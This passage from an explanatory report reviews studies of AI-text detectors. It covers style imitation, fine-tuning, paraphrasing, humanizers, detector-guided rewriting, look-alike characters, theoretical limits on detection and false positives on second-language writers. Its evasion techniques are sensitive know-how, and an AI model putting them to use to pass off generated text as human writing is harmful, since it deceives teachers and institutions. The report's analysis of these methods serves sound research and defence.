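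The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* describes it as striking that detectors with different methods share a weakness. But like Epoch, it relies on the outdated description of GPTZero as a perplexity detector. The shared weakness is much less surprising if all three products are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text.

The writers in Epoch's test were also well known, and the models had probably been trained on far more of their work than the five samples. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the author of 92% of recent stories by writers it said it knew well, but of none of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. Ruth's writing is presumably not in a chatbot's training data, so an imitation based on three of her school essays may be cruder than an imitation of a famous blogger. It may not be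 easier to detect, though, because it only has to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

### How close the imitations come to real writing

Some researchers argue that detection must fail as models improve. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives the formula behind this argument:

- lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − D)

The error here is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. D, the total variation distance, measures how different two sources of text are. If no text could come from both sources, D is 1 and a perfect detector is possible. If both sources produce every text with the same probability, D is 0 and the best detector can only guess, with an error of one half.

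The formula also gives a lower bound on D from a detector's measured error. On Epoch's passages, Pangram flagged no human text and missed 10% of the imitations, an average error of 5%, so D must be at least 0.9. For scientific writing alone, the average error was 12.5%, so D must be at least 0.75. These bounds take the measured rates at face value, and the true distances could be larger, since a better detector might find differences that Pangram missed. The imitations in this test were therefore still far from indistinguishable from the authors' own writing, and the formula gives no reason to think that Pangram had reached the limit of possible accuracy.

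### Rewriting answers in the style of 55 authors

Scores fell much further in a November 2026 study of a different product, the AI detector from QuillBot, a company that sells writing tools. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had Gemini rewrite 991 AI-written answers to everyday questions on topics such as cooking, budgeting and job searches. Gemini rewrote each answer in the style of one of 55 named authors, using an excerpt of that author's work as a sample.

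QuillBot gives each text an AI score from 0% to 100%. The median score fell from 100% before rewriting to 0% after, and the mean fell from 67.9% to 11.2%. Two thirds of the rewrites scored 0%.

However, the detector had already missed 292 of the 991 answers before any rewriting, scoring them below 50%, perhaps because they were short, with a median of 92 words. It is fairer to count only the 699 answers that scored at least 50%. About 90% of those fell below that mark after Gemini rewrote them.

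It is hard to say how much of this fall comes from imitating an author, because paraphrasing alone can lower a detector's score and Ameen and colleagues did not have Gemini rewrite the answers without a sample. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a set of test texts for detectors, includes this kind of comparison, in which a model writes a text on a given topic and then rewrites it. Comparing detector scores for plain rewrites like these with scores for rewrites based on a named author would show what the author's sample adds.

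The rewrites were also about four times as long as the originals and usually turned a short answer into an essay. Longer rewrites did not score lower than shorter ones, but this is only weak evidence against length as the explanation, because nearly all the rewrites were long. Nobody checked whether the rewrites still gave the same answers as the originals.

Some of the rewrites also contained real human writing, because Gemini had copied phrases from the sample. Ameen and colleagues measured what share of each rewrite's five-word sequences also appeared in the sample. Rewrites that shared more than a fifth of their sequences had a mean score of 1.5%, and 96% of them scored exactly 0%. Imitations of the humour writer Janelle Shane shared a median of 42% of their sequences with her sample. But copying can't explain the whole fall in scores, because the 663 rewrites that reused less than 5%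 still averaged only 15.2%.

Scores varied widely by author. For ten authors, among them the novelist Haruki Murakami and the columnist George Monbiot, every rewrite scored 0%. For six others the mean stayed above 50%, and none of the rewrites in the style of the journalist Fareed Zakaria or the physicist Brian Greene scored 0%. The answers Gemini rewrote and the wording of the prompt also varied by author, so some of the difference in scores may have little to do with style.

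### Why the kind of prose matters

The two tests seem to give conflicting results for serious, explanatory writing. In Epoch's test, scientific imitations got past the detectors most often. In the QuillBot study, the writers whose imitated styles stayed detectable mostly write explanatory prose about science, policy or ideas, while those whose imitated styles scored 0% more often write in a personal or conversational way.

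Ameen and colleagues suggest that QuillBot's detector may treat measured explanatory prose as AI-like no matter who wrote it. They did not test this, but propose running each author's own writing through the detector. If they are right, Greene himself could be falsely accused of using AI. The idea does not fit the results for the detectors in Epoch's test, which wrongly flagged human scientific passages in only one of 495 verdicts. The two studies also cover different kinds of writing, since a research paper differs from a popular physics essay, and even more from budgeting advice written in the style of such an essay.

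When models wrote Epoch's plain scientific passages from a short prompt, Pangram and Originality.ai caught all 99 and GPTZero caught 98. A chatbot's default scientific prose must therefore differ clearly from a scientist's, even though scientific writing is highly conventional. It is plausible but untested that models can pick up scientific style easily once they have seen samples, because a physicist's paper has fewer peculiarities to get wrong than a novelist's voice does. One test would be to check whether imitations of scientists are closer to their originals than imitations of novelists are.

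Detectors may also be less likely to flag formal prose. Pangram's network could learn this pattern if many of the human documents found by its hard-negative mining are stiff and formal. Originality.ai's results fit such a trade-off between false positives and missed imitations. It wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages and missed only 5% of the fiction imitations, but flagged one of the 165 human scientific passages and missed 29% of the scientific imitations. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human text in any genre, so their verdicts can't show whether the same thing happened. Their raw scores might, if human scientific passages scored closer to the threshold than human fiction did.

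Gemini's imitations may have done so well against Pangram partly because Pangram is worse at detecting Gemini's text in general, scientific or not. Pangram had told its users that text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models was sometimes passing as human, and it released version 3.3 in May 2026 to fix this. The model card (Pangram, 2026) lists recent Claude and GPT models, but not Gemini, as the ones the new version catches better. According to company figures relayed in *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), version 3.3.2, which Epoch tested, missed 5.1% of Gemini's ordinary text, compared with 2.0% of AI text overall. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pangram caught all 99 of Gemini's plain passages in Epoch's test, and GPTZero also had its highest miss rate, 36%, on Gemini's scientific imitations.

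### Training a model on one author's books

Showing a model samples in a prompt doesn't change the model itself. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, changes its parameters and can alter its default style much more deeply.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared the two methods. They first had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate 50 celebrated authors from a prompt that contained 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, in three steps:

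1. They bought the author's complete works as ebooks and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt.
3. They trained the copy to produce the excerpt when given the description.

Each trained copy then wrote one new passage from a description of an excerpt that was not in its training data. The table shows how often the detectors flagged each kind of text as AI, which here means a score of 0.9 or more.

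| Text | Number of passages | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitations by trained human writers | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| AI imitations from a prompt | 150 | 97% | 91% |
| AI imitations after fine-tuning | 30 | 3% | 0% |

The 3% is one passage out of 30. Even allowing for so small a sample, Pangram's true catch rate on text like this is unlikely to be above about 17%. Copying doesn't seem to explain the low rate, because Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the passages and found no verbatim borrowing from the books. Copying may be part of the reason in the QuillBot study.

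The results for prompted imitations are close to Epoch's, despite the older models and detector versions. Pangram missed 3% of the prompted literary imitations here and 1% of the fiction in Epoch's test. Including many writing samples in the prompt seldom seems to be enough to hide AI fiction from Pangram, while fine-tuning seems to hide nearly all of it.

Clichés are part of the reason. Readers with training in creative writing disliked the prompted passages that Pangram scored as most AI-like, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and their dislike. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These readers also judged the fine-tuned passages closer to the author's style than the human writers' attempts about 74% of the time. Xu and colleagues' results suggest, more broadly, that training on books undoes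 some of the chatbot style that instruction tuning introduced, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test this.

The training was cheap, at a median of $81 per author including the cost of generating the text, but it needed a lot of writing. At the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues give, even the least expensive case paid for training on nearly 900,000 tokens, or several books' worth. That requirement is a small obstacle for a novelist or anyone who wants to pass as one. Ruth has not written that much, and nobody in these studies fine-tuned a model on a handful of student essays.

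### What the companies have done since

The Decoder's account of Epoch's test includes no reply from Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai. Pangram released a new version on 29 July 2026, and *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives it a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company also reports that it catches 98.8% of text from 13 humanizers. Neither the report's abstract nor that article gives a figure for text that imitates a particular writer. GPTZero advertises a false-positive rate below 0.03% for its version 5.0, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects imitations either.

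Pangram says some of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it does not use them because they wrongly flag more human writing as AI-generated. It may face the same choice with text that mimics a particular writer.

Desai and colleagues, one of whom co-founded Pangram, have since tested version 4.1 on 24 public collections of text. It flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English and caught about 97% of the fully AI-written ones. Its miss rate of about 3% is roughly nine times the rate the company published for version 4, which was measured mostly on ordinary AI text.

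## What rewording and character changes do to detectors

A text can get past a detector by losing the features that the detector scores, even if it doesn't imitate a particular writer. Paraphrasing replaces the words, which changes the token probabilities and removes the stock phrasing that mark text as AI-generated. Humanizers also reword text, but they are trained or instructed specifically to lower detectors' scores. Substituting look-alike characters changes how a program splits words into tokens, while the words look the same to a reader.

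### Paraphrasing

In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues released DIPPER, a language model built to paraphrase. Its paraphrases evaded the detectors of the time while largely keeping the original meaning, and *DAMAGE* credits that finding with starting the boom in humanizers.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a much smaller model to paraphrase 1,000 passages written by GPT-2. The AUC of DetectGPT, which scores a text using the probabilities that a language model gives it, fell from 0.97 to 0.60. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa classifier did better, catching about 92% of the paraphrased passages, down from 100%, with false positives held to 1%. (The paper's introduction gives bigger falls, to 0.25 and 60%.) DetectGPT depends on the words that GPT-2 tends to choose, and the paraphrasing model had replaced many of them with its own. Sadasivan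 and colleagues suspect that the trained classifiers did better partly because they had already seen some of the test's human articles in training.

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which an AI company stores everything its model writes and searches the store for passages with the same meaning as the text being checked. Sadasivan and colleagues found that this method caught nearly all AI text after one round of paraphrasing but less than about 60% after five. It also creates a new way to frame someone, since a teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's own essay, and the original would match the stored paraphrase.

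By 2024 rewording had become a standard test. RAID, a public collection of more than six million texts according to *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), includes texts that have been paraphrased, had synonyms swapped in or had characters altered. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine open detectors on a sample of RAID. Paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the AUC of Binoculars from 0.85 to 0.94, but with the threshold set for 1% false positives, it reduced the share of AI text that Binoculars caught from 74% to 68%.

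Both results can be true because AUC compares every AI text with every human text, while the catch rate counts only the AI texts that score above one strict threshold. Paraphrasing made the AI texts' scores more alike. It probably raised the scores of AI texts that had passed for human, which increases AUC, and lowered some of the highest scores to below the threshold.

Shill and Nandi also used DIPPER to paraphrase the human texts, which most such tests leave unchanged. Binoculars then flagged 14% of them, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, at thresholds that flagged about 1% of the originals. The paraphrasing had evidently introduced patterns that these detectors flag. Whether these flags are false positives is debatable, since a person wrote each text but a model chose its final wording. If Ruth wrote her essay herself and then ran it through a paraphraser, a detector might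 flag it for the paraphraser's phrasing.

Swapping in synonyms changed about a fifth of the words, kept the meaning better than DIPPER did, and cut Binoculars' catch rate from 74% to 30%. AI text consists largely of high-probability words, so replacing some of them with less likely ones removes much of what Binoculars measures. The swaps shifted the scores of human text less than half as much. The catch rates of the two trained classifiers in the test fell much less, but they had caught under a quarter of the AI text before the swaps.

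Commercial detectors also differed in how well they handled rewording. In *DAMAGE*, a January 2025 paper by Pangram's staff, Pangram's new detector caught 93% of RAID's paraphrased academic texts and 97% of its academic texts with synonyms swapped in, at a 5% false-positive rate. GPTZero caught 64% and 61%.

### Changing the vocabulary from the start

A model can also produce unusual wording in its first draft, without a second program to reword it. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test of this by Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and colleagues. They took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer-security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write a counterpart to each, and ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors.

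Across the five detectors, false-positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false-negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. These ranges mostly reflect differences between the products. Two performed well, and the two worst figures probably belong to different detectors, because a program that flags most human papers is unlikely to miss nearly all the AI ones.

The researchers then made one small change, asking the model for more complex vocabulary. According to the university, this left the detectors "basically useless". Its announcement doesn't name the products or give error rates for the second round, so it's unclear how much worse the two good detectors performed. A plausible explanation is that rarer words raise a text's perplexity and make it less like the default chatbot style that classifiers have learned.

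Traynor concludes that nobody has the tools to measure what share of academic work is AI-generated. That is a strong objection to estimates from detectors that flag many human papers. But a detector that rarely flags human writing would still give a usable minimum for that share, even if it misses reworded AI text.

### Humanizers

*DAMAGE* examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers. Some were language models told to write more like a person, and others mainly replaced words with dictionary synonyms. The worst inserted nonsense, invented citations or strings of question marks. Even for the best group, GPT-4o rated the humanized passage more fluent than the original only 26% of the time.

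*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* measured how much one commercial humanizer affects detection. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, roughly half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: one refined from the abstract alone, one refined with the full article as context, and one written from scratch based on the article. The researchers scored everything with Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5, ran it through the humanizer and scored it again. The table gives a range where results for the two periods differ.

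| Kind of abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals from 2013–15, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Refined from the abstract alone, missed | 20–36% | 52–62% |
| Refined with the article for context, missed | 18–20% | 49–55% |
| Written from the article, missed | 3% | 15–16% |
| All three AI versions after humanizing, missed | 97–99% | 96% |

The paper concludes from this that someone who writes an abstract and has a model improve the prose runs a considerable risk of being flagged, while someone who has a model write the whole abstract and then humanizes it runs almost none. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because Gemini was asked to refine the abstracts into better, more human-sounding prose, not just to correct their grammar. The detectors' near-total failure on humanized abstracts doesn't depend on those instructions. The researchers did not check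 whether the humanized abstracts still described the articles correctly.

Humanizing also reduced the agreement between the two detectors. The rank correlation between their scores fell from about 0.73 to between 0.10 and 0.19. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far verdicts agree beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from just over 0.5 to about 0.2. Each detector missed at least 96% of the humanized AI versions, so both must have called at least 92% of them human, but they no longer agreed on which few to flag. A school that required two detectors to agree would therefore catch even fewer than either detector alone.

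The humanizer made the abstracts longer and plainer. Words of ten or more letters fell from 18% of the text to 14%, and words from a standard list of academic vocabulary fell from 16% to 12%. Before humanizing, abstracts with more of both kinds of word had tended to score higher, which may help explain why Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology originals but only 2% of the chemistry ones. This seems to conflict with the Florida result, where fancier vocabulary lowered detection. The two findings may both hold if chatbots already favour the academic words on the list and "more complex" vocabulary meant rarer words, but neither team tested this.

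Results from one humanizer don't generalize to all of them. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram caught nearly all the text that a different humanizer had rewritten. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined the October 2026 output of 11 commercial humanizers, scored by seven commercial detectors. The average probability of "human" was about 0.67, but averages for individual humanizers ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. A detector's miss rate on humanized text therefore means little without the names and versions of the humanizers used.

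Wang and colleagues focused mainly on what rewriting does to facts. They checked 20 source texts containing numbers, names or quoted phrases. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the texts had at least one such item changed or dropped. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. Quoted phrases were the least likely to survive, and no tool kept more than 4 of 15 word for word. The tools that evaded detection best were not consistently the ones that altered the most. If Ruth's essay dates the outbreak of war to 1914, a humanized version may change or drop the date, and a teacher can notice a wrong date without software.

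### Attack and reply

Humanized text is harder to detect when a detector guides the rewriting. In Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues' *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), a language model paraphrases a text while a detector scores the possible next tokens, and the program keeps the one that makes the text look most human. Plain paraphrasing by the same model increased the share of AI text that the detectors Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Paraphrasing guided by OpenAI's RoBERTa detector cut that share by 99% for Fast-DetectGPT and 64% for RADAR. The average cut across eight detectors was 88%, and the text usually lost only a little quality.

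Text optimised against one detector also fools others that work differently. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors converge on the same picture of human writing because they all have to avoid false positives. Changes that make a text score as more human on one detector would then do the same on the others. The eight detectors tested included two that look for watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output), but none of the leading commercial products.

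Pangram's staff had tried a defence a few months earlier, in *DAMAGE*. They ran both human and AI documents through humanizers and added the results to the training data, still labelled by their original source. The network therefore had to learn to ignore the humanizer's changes and rely on what remained of the original human or AI writing. The table shows results on student essays, many by people writing in a second language.

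| Detector | Humanized AI text caught at 5% false positives | Humanized AI text caught at the default threshold | Human text flagged at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 28% | 30% | 5.4% |
| GPTZero | 60% | 35% | 1.5% |
| Pangram's network, no humanized training text | 96% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Same, trained on the best humanizers' output | 98% | 97% | 3.4% |
| Same, trained on all the humanizers' output | 99% | 99% | 6.0% |

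At the default threshold, the extra training raised the catch rate from 73% to 97% but made false positives more than ten times as common. When both versions are held to a 5% false positive rate, the gain shrinks to two or three percentage points. Most of the improvement at the default threshold therefore came from flagging more text, which Pangram could have achieved by lowering the old threshold. The company cites this kind of trade-off to explain why it doesn't release its most sensitive models.

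*DAMAGE* also attacks its own detector, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on humanized essays that had fooled it. The detector still caught 93% of the fine-tuned model's output at the default threshold. This result is encouraging for Pangram, but the attack was weaker than Cheng and colleagues' because it used past successes as training data and did not use the detector to guide the choice of each token.

### Look-alike characters

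The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same in most fonts, but a computer stores them as different characters. English words with a Cyrillic letter in the middle are rare in the text used to train language models, so the program that prepares text for a model breaks them into fragments.

The earlier example, "The war began in 1914", had five tokens and a perplexity of 5.5. Suppose a look-alike letter splits "war" into three fragments, with invented probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The sentence now has seven tokens, and its perplexity rises to about 16 even if the other words keep their old probabilities. A detector that treats high perplexity as a sign of human writing will then rate the sentence as more likely to be human-written.

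Classifiers fail for another reason. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) examined the lists of numbers that one classifier computes to represent texts. Unaltered human and AI texts formed two separate groups. Altered texts formed a third, with human and AI mixed together, in a region the classifier had not learned to divide. Across seven open detectors, the average correlation between verdicts and true authorship fell from 0.64 to about zero. Most of the detectors labeled nearly everything human, but two labeled nearly everything AI.

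This second outcome can hurt innocent writers, particularly when the changes are invisible characters, since formatting can introduce them into a document. When Shill and Nandi inserted such characters into human texts, a simple probability-based detector flagged 98% of them and Binoculars flagged 62%, at thresholds meant to flag 1%. Upgrading the language models inside Fast-DetectGPT made it more accurate on clean text but raised the share of altered human texts it flagged from 2% to nearly 100%.

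Unlike a paraphrase, these changes are easy to undo. When Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters and replaced 47 common look-alikes with the letters they imitate, the 98% false-positive rate fell to 1%, and the detectors recovered at least 86% of their original catch rates on text with look-alikes. A much larger replacement table did worse because it also altered ordinary documents, for example by turning a look-alike capital "I" into a lower-case "l".

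Neither team tested Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai, and any company can clean a text before scoring it. Look-alike letters are themselves fairly good evidence of tampering, since a student seldom types a Cyrillic letter inside an English word by accident.

### A limit on every detector

Cleaning can restore altered characters, but it can't recover the original wording of a paraphrased text. The earlier formula for the lowest possible error, ½ × (1 − D), limits how well any detector can cope with such rewording, and it has a counterpart for AUC. Sadasivan and colleagues write the total variation distance as TV instead of D, and prove that for any detector

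- AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof needs only a little geometry. TV is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the human source and the AI source give to the same set of texts. The texts that a detector flags at some threshold are one such set. A human text falls into it with a probability equal to the false-positive rate, and an AI text with a probability equal to the catch rate. Therefore

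- catch rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

AUC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, inside a square with sides of length 1. The inequality means the curve can't go above a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The corner above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. The AUC is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula.

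If TV is 0.5, the highest possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. If TV is 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. The inequality for the catch rate is more useful to a school. With false positives held to 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of AI text when TV is 0.5 and 21% when TV is 0.2. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Critics accept the theorem but dispute how large TV is and whether it will shrink. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it will, because better models imitate human text more closely. Their evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial sequences of three tokens, and from GPT-2 models of increasing size. They acknowledge that estimating the true distance between real bodies of text is extremely difficult. Pangram's failure on the humanized abstracts doesn't settle the dispute, because a detector's results can show that TV is large but not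 that it is small.

The distance also depends on what one measures. Suppose a detector counts only the commas in an essay, and the counts have the same distribution for people and models. TV for the comma counts is then zero and the AUC can't exceed 0.5, even if the essays differ in every other way. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) states the general rule that a cruder score can lose separation but never create it. A small distance between a few features therefore doesn't show that whole texts are hard to tell apart.

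More text can also increase the distance. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if human and AI text differ at all, TV approaches 1 as the number of independent samples from one source grows. If TV is 0.2 for one essay, standard inequalities imply that it is at least 0.87 for a batch of 100. This helps a website that has hundreds of posts by the same account. But a teacher usually has one essay, and its sentences are not independent. Schnell also notes that a longer text does not necessarily bring the error close to zero.

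The formula also treats human writing as a single source. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026), every student is a separate source, unknown to the teacher. Suppose that a share π of students write in a way that lies within a distance δ of AI text. A detector that catches a share β of AI text must then have an average false-positive rate of at least

- π × (β − δ)

With π = 10%, δ = 0.05 and β = 80%, the result is 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 students. If the school insists that no student face a risk above 1%, and the nearest student is at distance 0.05, no detector, however good, can catch more than 6% of AI text.

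Garland's inequality is sound, but these values of π and δ are illustrative and chosen to match high published error rates. Results from the best current detectors suggest much smaller values. Pangram 4.1 produced no false positives on the 9,687 human documents in Desai and colleagues' test. By the same arithmetic, documents from sources within 0.05 of the test's AI text are unlikely to have made up more than about one in 3,000 of those human documents. However, a particular class may contain a larger share of such writers than a set of public documents does, and humanized text may be closer to human writing than the AI text in that test. Garland's proposed remedies, such as oral examinations and profiles built from several pieces of a student's work, all add evidence beyond the single text.

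Rewording also doesn't necessarily bring AI text closer to human writing, because the rewriting model leaves its own patterns in the text. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small chatbot made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect, and heavier rewriting moved their scores toward the 0.5 threshold but not cleanly into the human range. Wang and colleagues ran an open humanizer on AI rewrites of American government texts. Binoculars did slightly better on the humanized versions (AUC 0.65) than on the AI rewrites before humanizing (0.54). When they asked Jev, a general-purpose model, who had produced each text, it reached 0.86 on the humanized versions but also misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI.

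These traces may come mostly from using chatbots for the rewriting. Xu and colleagues found that GPTZero and Pangram score text from base models as mostly human. They then turned such models into paraphrasers with as little extra training as possible and ran texts through them repeatedly. This gave a better balance between preserving meaning and evading the two detectors than the other methods they tried.

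## Why second-language writers are wrongly flagged, and whether they still are

Paraphrasing and mimicry help AI text pass as human. Detectors also make the opposite mistake of flagging human writing, and critics most often say this happens to people writing in a second language. This criticism dates from 2023, when the popular detectors were much cruder than the best ones are now.

### The TOEFL essays

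In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for speakers of other languages, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. They took the TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum.

On average, the seven detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 were flagged by at least one.

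Liang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether vocabulary was responsible. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. They also asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT chose many of the words in the simplified essays. The detectors may have flagged some of those essays for ChatGPT's wording rather than for plain English. The enriched essays avoid this problem, because ChatGPT rewrote them too and the detectors still flagged them far less often than the students' own versions.

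The same technique also helped entirely AI-generated text evade detectors. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 31 AI-generated college application essays in more literary language, the highest detection rate among the detectors fell from 100% to 13%.

### How a small vocabulary lowers perplexity

Detectors that treat low perplexity as a sign of AI tend to flag anyone who uses common words in common orders. The earlier example, "The war began in 1914", had a perplexity of about 5.5, with a probability of 0.2 for "began". Suppose a writer with a larger vocabulary chooses "erupted" instead, and a model gives that word a probability of 0.01. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 10. A writer who doesn't know "erupted" will write "began", and will make similar safe choices throughout the text.

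The TOEFL results fit this explanation. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, and enriching the vocabulary raised the essays' perplexity. Liang and colleagues also examined the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference with a deadline before ChatGPT's release. Authors in countries where English is not the native language wrote abstracts with lower perplexity, even after the researchers accounted for the papers' review scores. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and the country where someone works is only a rough guide to their first language.

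In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) remeasured the two sets of English essays with a newer model, Llama 3.2. The average log-perplexity was 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, or perplexities of about 12 and 20. If both sets roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen TOEFL essay would have lower perplexity than a randomly chosen American one about 80% of the time. The gap in the English essays is therefore not specific to GPT-2, the early model inside most of the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested.

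Second-language writers also make grammatical mistakes, which raise perplexity. If the writer puts "The war begin in 1914" and the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.0005, the sentence's perplexity rises to about 18. Which effect is larger may depend on the language. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 Czech essays by foreign learners with 450 by Czech schoolchildren. The learners' essays had higher log-perplexity, 3.48 against 3.19. They suggest that learners have more chances to make mistakes in Czech than in English because Czech has many word endings.

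The learners' essays became more predictable as their Czech improved, with the average falling to 2.97 among the most proficient. If English works the same way, a perplexity-based detector is most likely to wrongly flag students whose grammar is nearly correct but whose vocabulary is still small, while beginners get some protection from mistakes that make their writing less predictable.

### What else differed between the groups

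Besides language, the TOEFL and American essays differed in topic, purpose, and the age and country of their writers. Someone preparing for a timed exam may rely on stock phrases whatever their first language, and the American thirteen-year-olds' spelling mistakes probably make a perplexity-based detector less likely to flag their essays. Part of the gap between 61% and 5% may therefore come from what the American essays had in common rather than from the TOEFL writers' English. A fairer test would have compared TOEFL essays with essays by native speakers of the same age on the same exam questions.

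Even small differences between two collections can look like bias. One detector trained by Al Ali and colleagues wrongly flagged 48% of the foreign learners' essays but only 28% of the Czech children's. The gap arose because the children's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that the detector had apparently learned to associate with human writing. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the children's essays, a higher rate than for the learners' essays.

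Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that other detectors might behave differently, but they strongly advised against using detectors in schools, especially on work by second-language writers. Given the error rates they had measured, this was good advice in 2023, whether the errors came from the writers' language or the kind of essay.

### The same manuscript before and after editing

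*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids comparing different people by comparing two versions of the same text. It uses 135,389 documents that second-language writers sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025, each paired with the version that a native-speaking editor returned. Both versions have the same author, topic and argument, so a change in a detector's score must come from the editing.

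About half the documents were academic work, and more than a third were application materials. Editors were supposed to correct grammar and improve wording without changing the meaning. Company policy allowed AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but banned AI rewriting. The median document had additions and deletions equal to about 17.5% of its original length.

The researchers ran 13 openly available detectors on both versions. The table shows results for eight of them on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as free of AI text.

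| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

(The paper's appendix gives somewhat different rates for the same documents. MAGE, for example, falls from 21.9% to 8.9%.)

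The range from 0% to 100% depends heavily on how Park and colleagues set the thresholds. They converted most of the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything from 0.5 upwards, instead of using the threshold that each detector's developers recommend. For one simple detector, which scores a text by its average log-probability, this meant flagging any text with a perplexity below about 148. The American eighth-graders' essays had an average perplexity of about 20 with Llama 3.2, so this threshold would catch almost any fluent English. That detector flagged 99.8% of the manuscripts, but we can learn little about second-language writers from that figure.

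The result for Binoculars is also hard to interpret. The paper's conversion formula counts a ratio above 1 as AI, whereas Hans and colleagues, who built Binoculars, count a ratio *below* 0.901 as AI. Unless Park and colleagues inverted the ratio before applying their formula, they used the scale in reverse.

RoBERTa's 93% isn't by itself a sign of bias against second-language writers either, because the detector is useless for any writer's text. It wrongly flagged most of the human text in Jabarian and Imas's test, which covered novels, news and other ordinary writing.

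The changes in score are more informative because they don't depend on where the threshold lies. Scores from MAGE, a trained classifier, fell by an average of 0.13 after editing, ranging from 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents to 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. Removing the marks of second-language writing also cut MAGE's false positives by more than half. This is fairly direct evidence that those marks had made the writers more likely to be flagged.

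Scores from Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which work from a language model's word probabilities, rose after editing instead, so an author who paid to have the English corrected became more likely to be flagged. Grammar mistakes had apparently made these manuscripts less predictable, as they did in the Czech essays.

This doesn't contradict the TOEFL experiment, where better English reduced the number of flags, because the two kinds of editing differed. ChatGPT had instructions to improve the students' word choices, and richer vocabulary makes a text less predictable. Wordvice's editors corrected mistakes, which makes a text more predictable, and left the range of vocabulary almost unchanged. In a sample of 6,000 documents, the number of different words as a share of all words rose only from 0.407 to 0.412.

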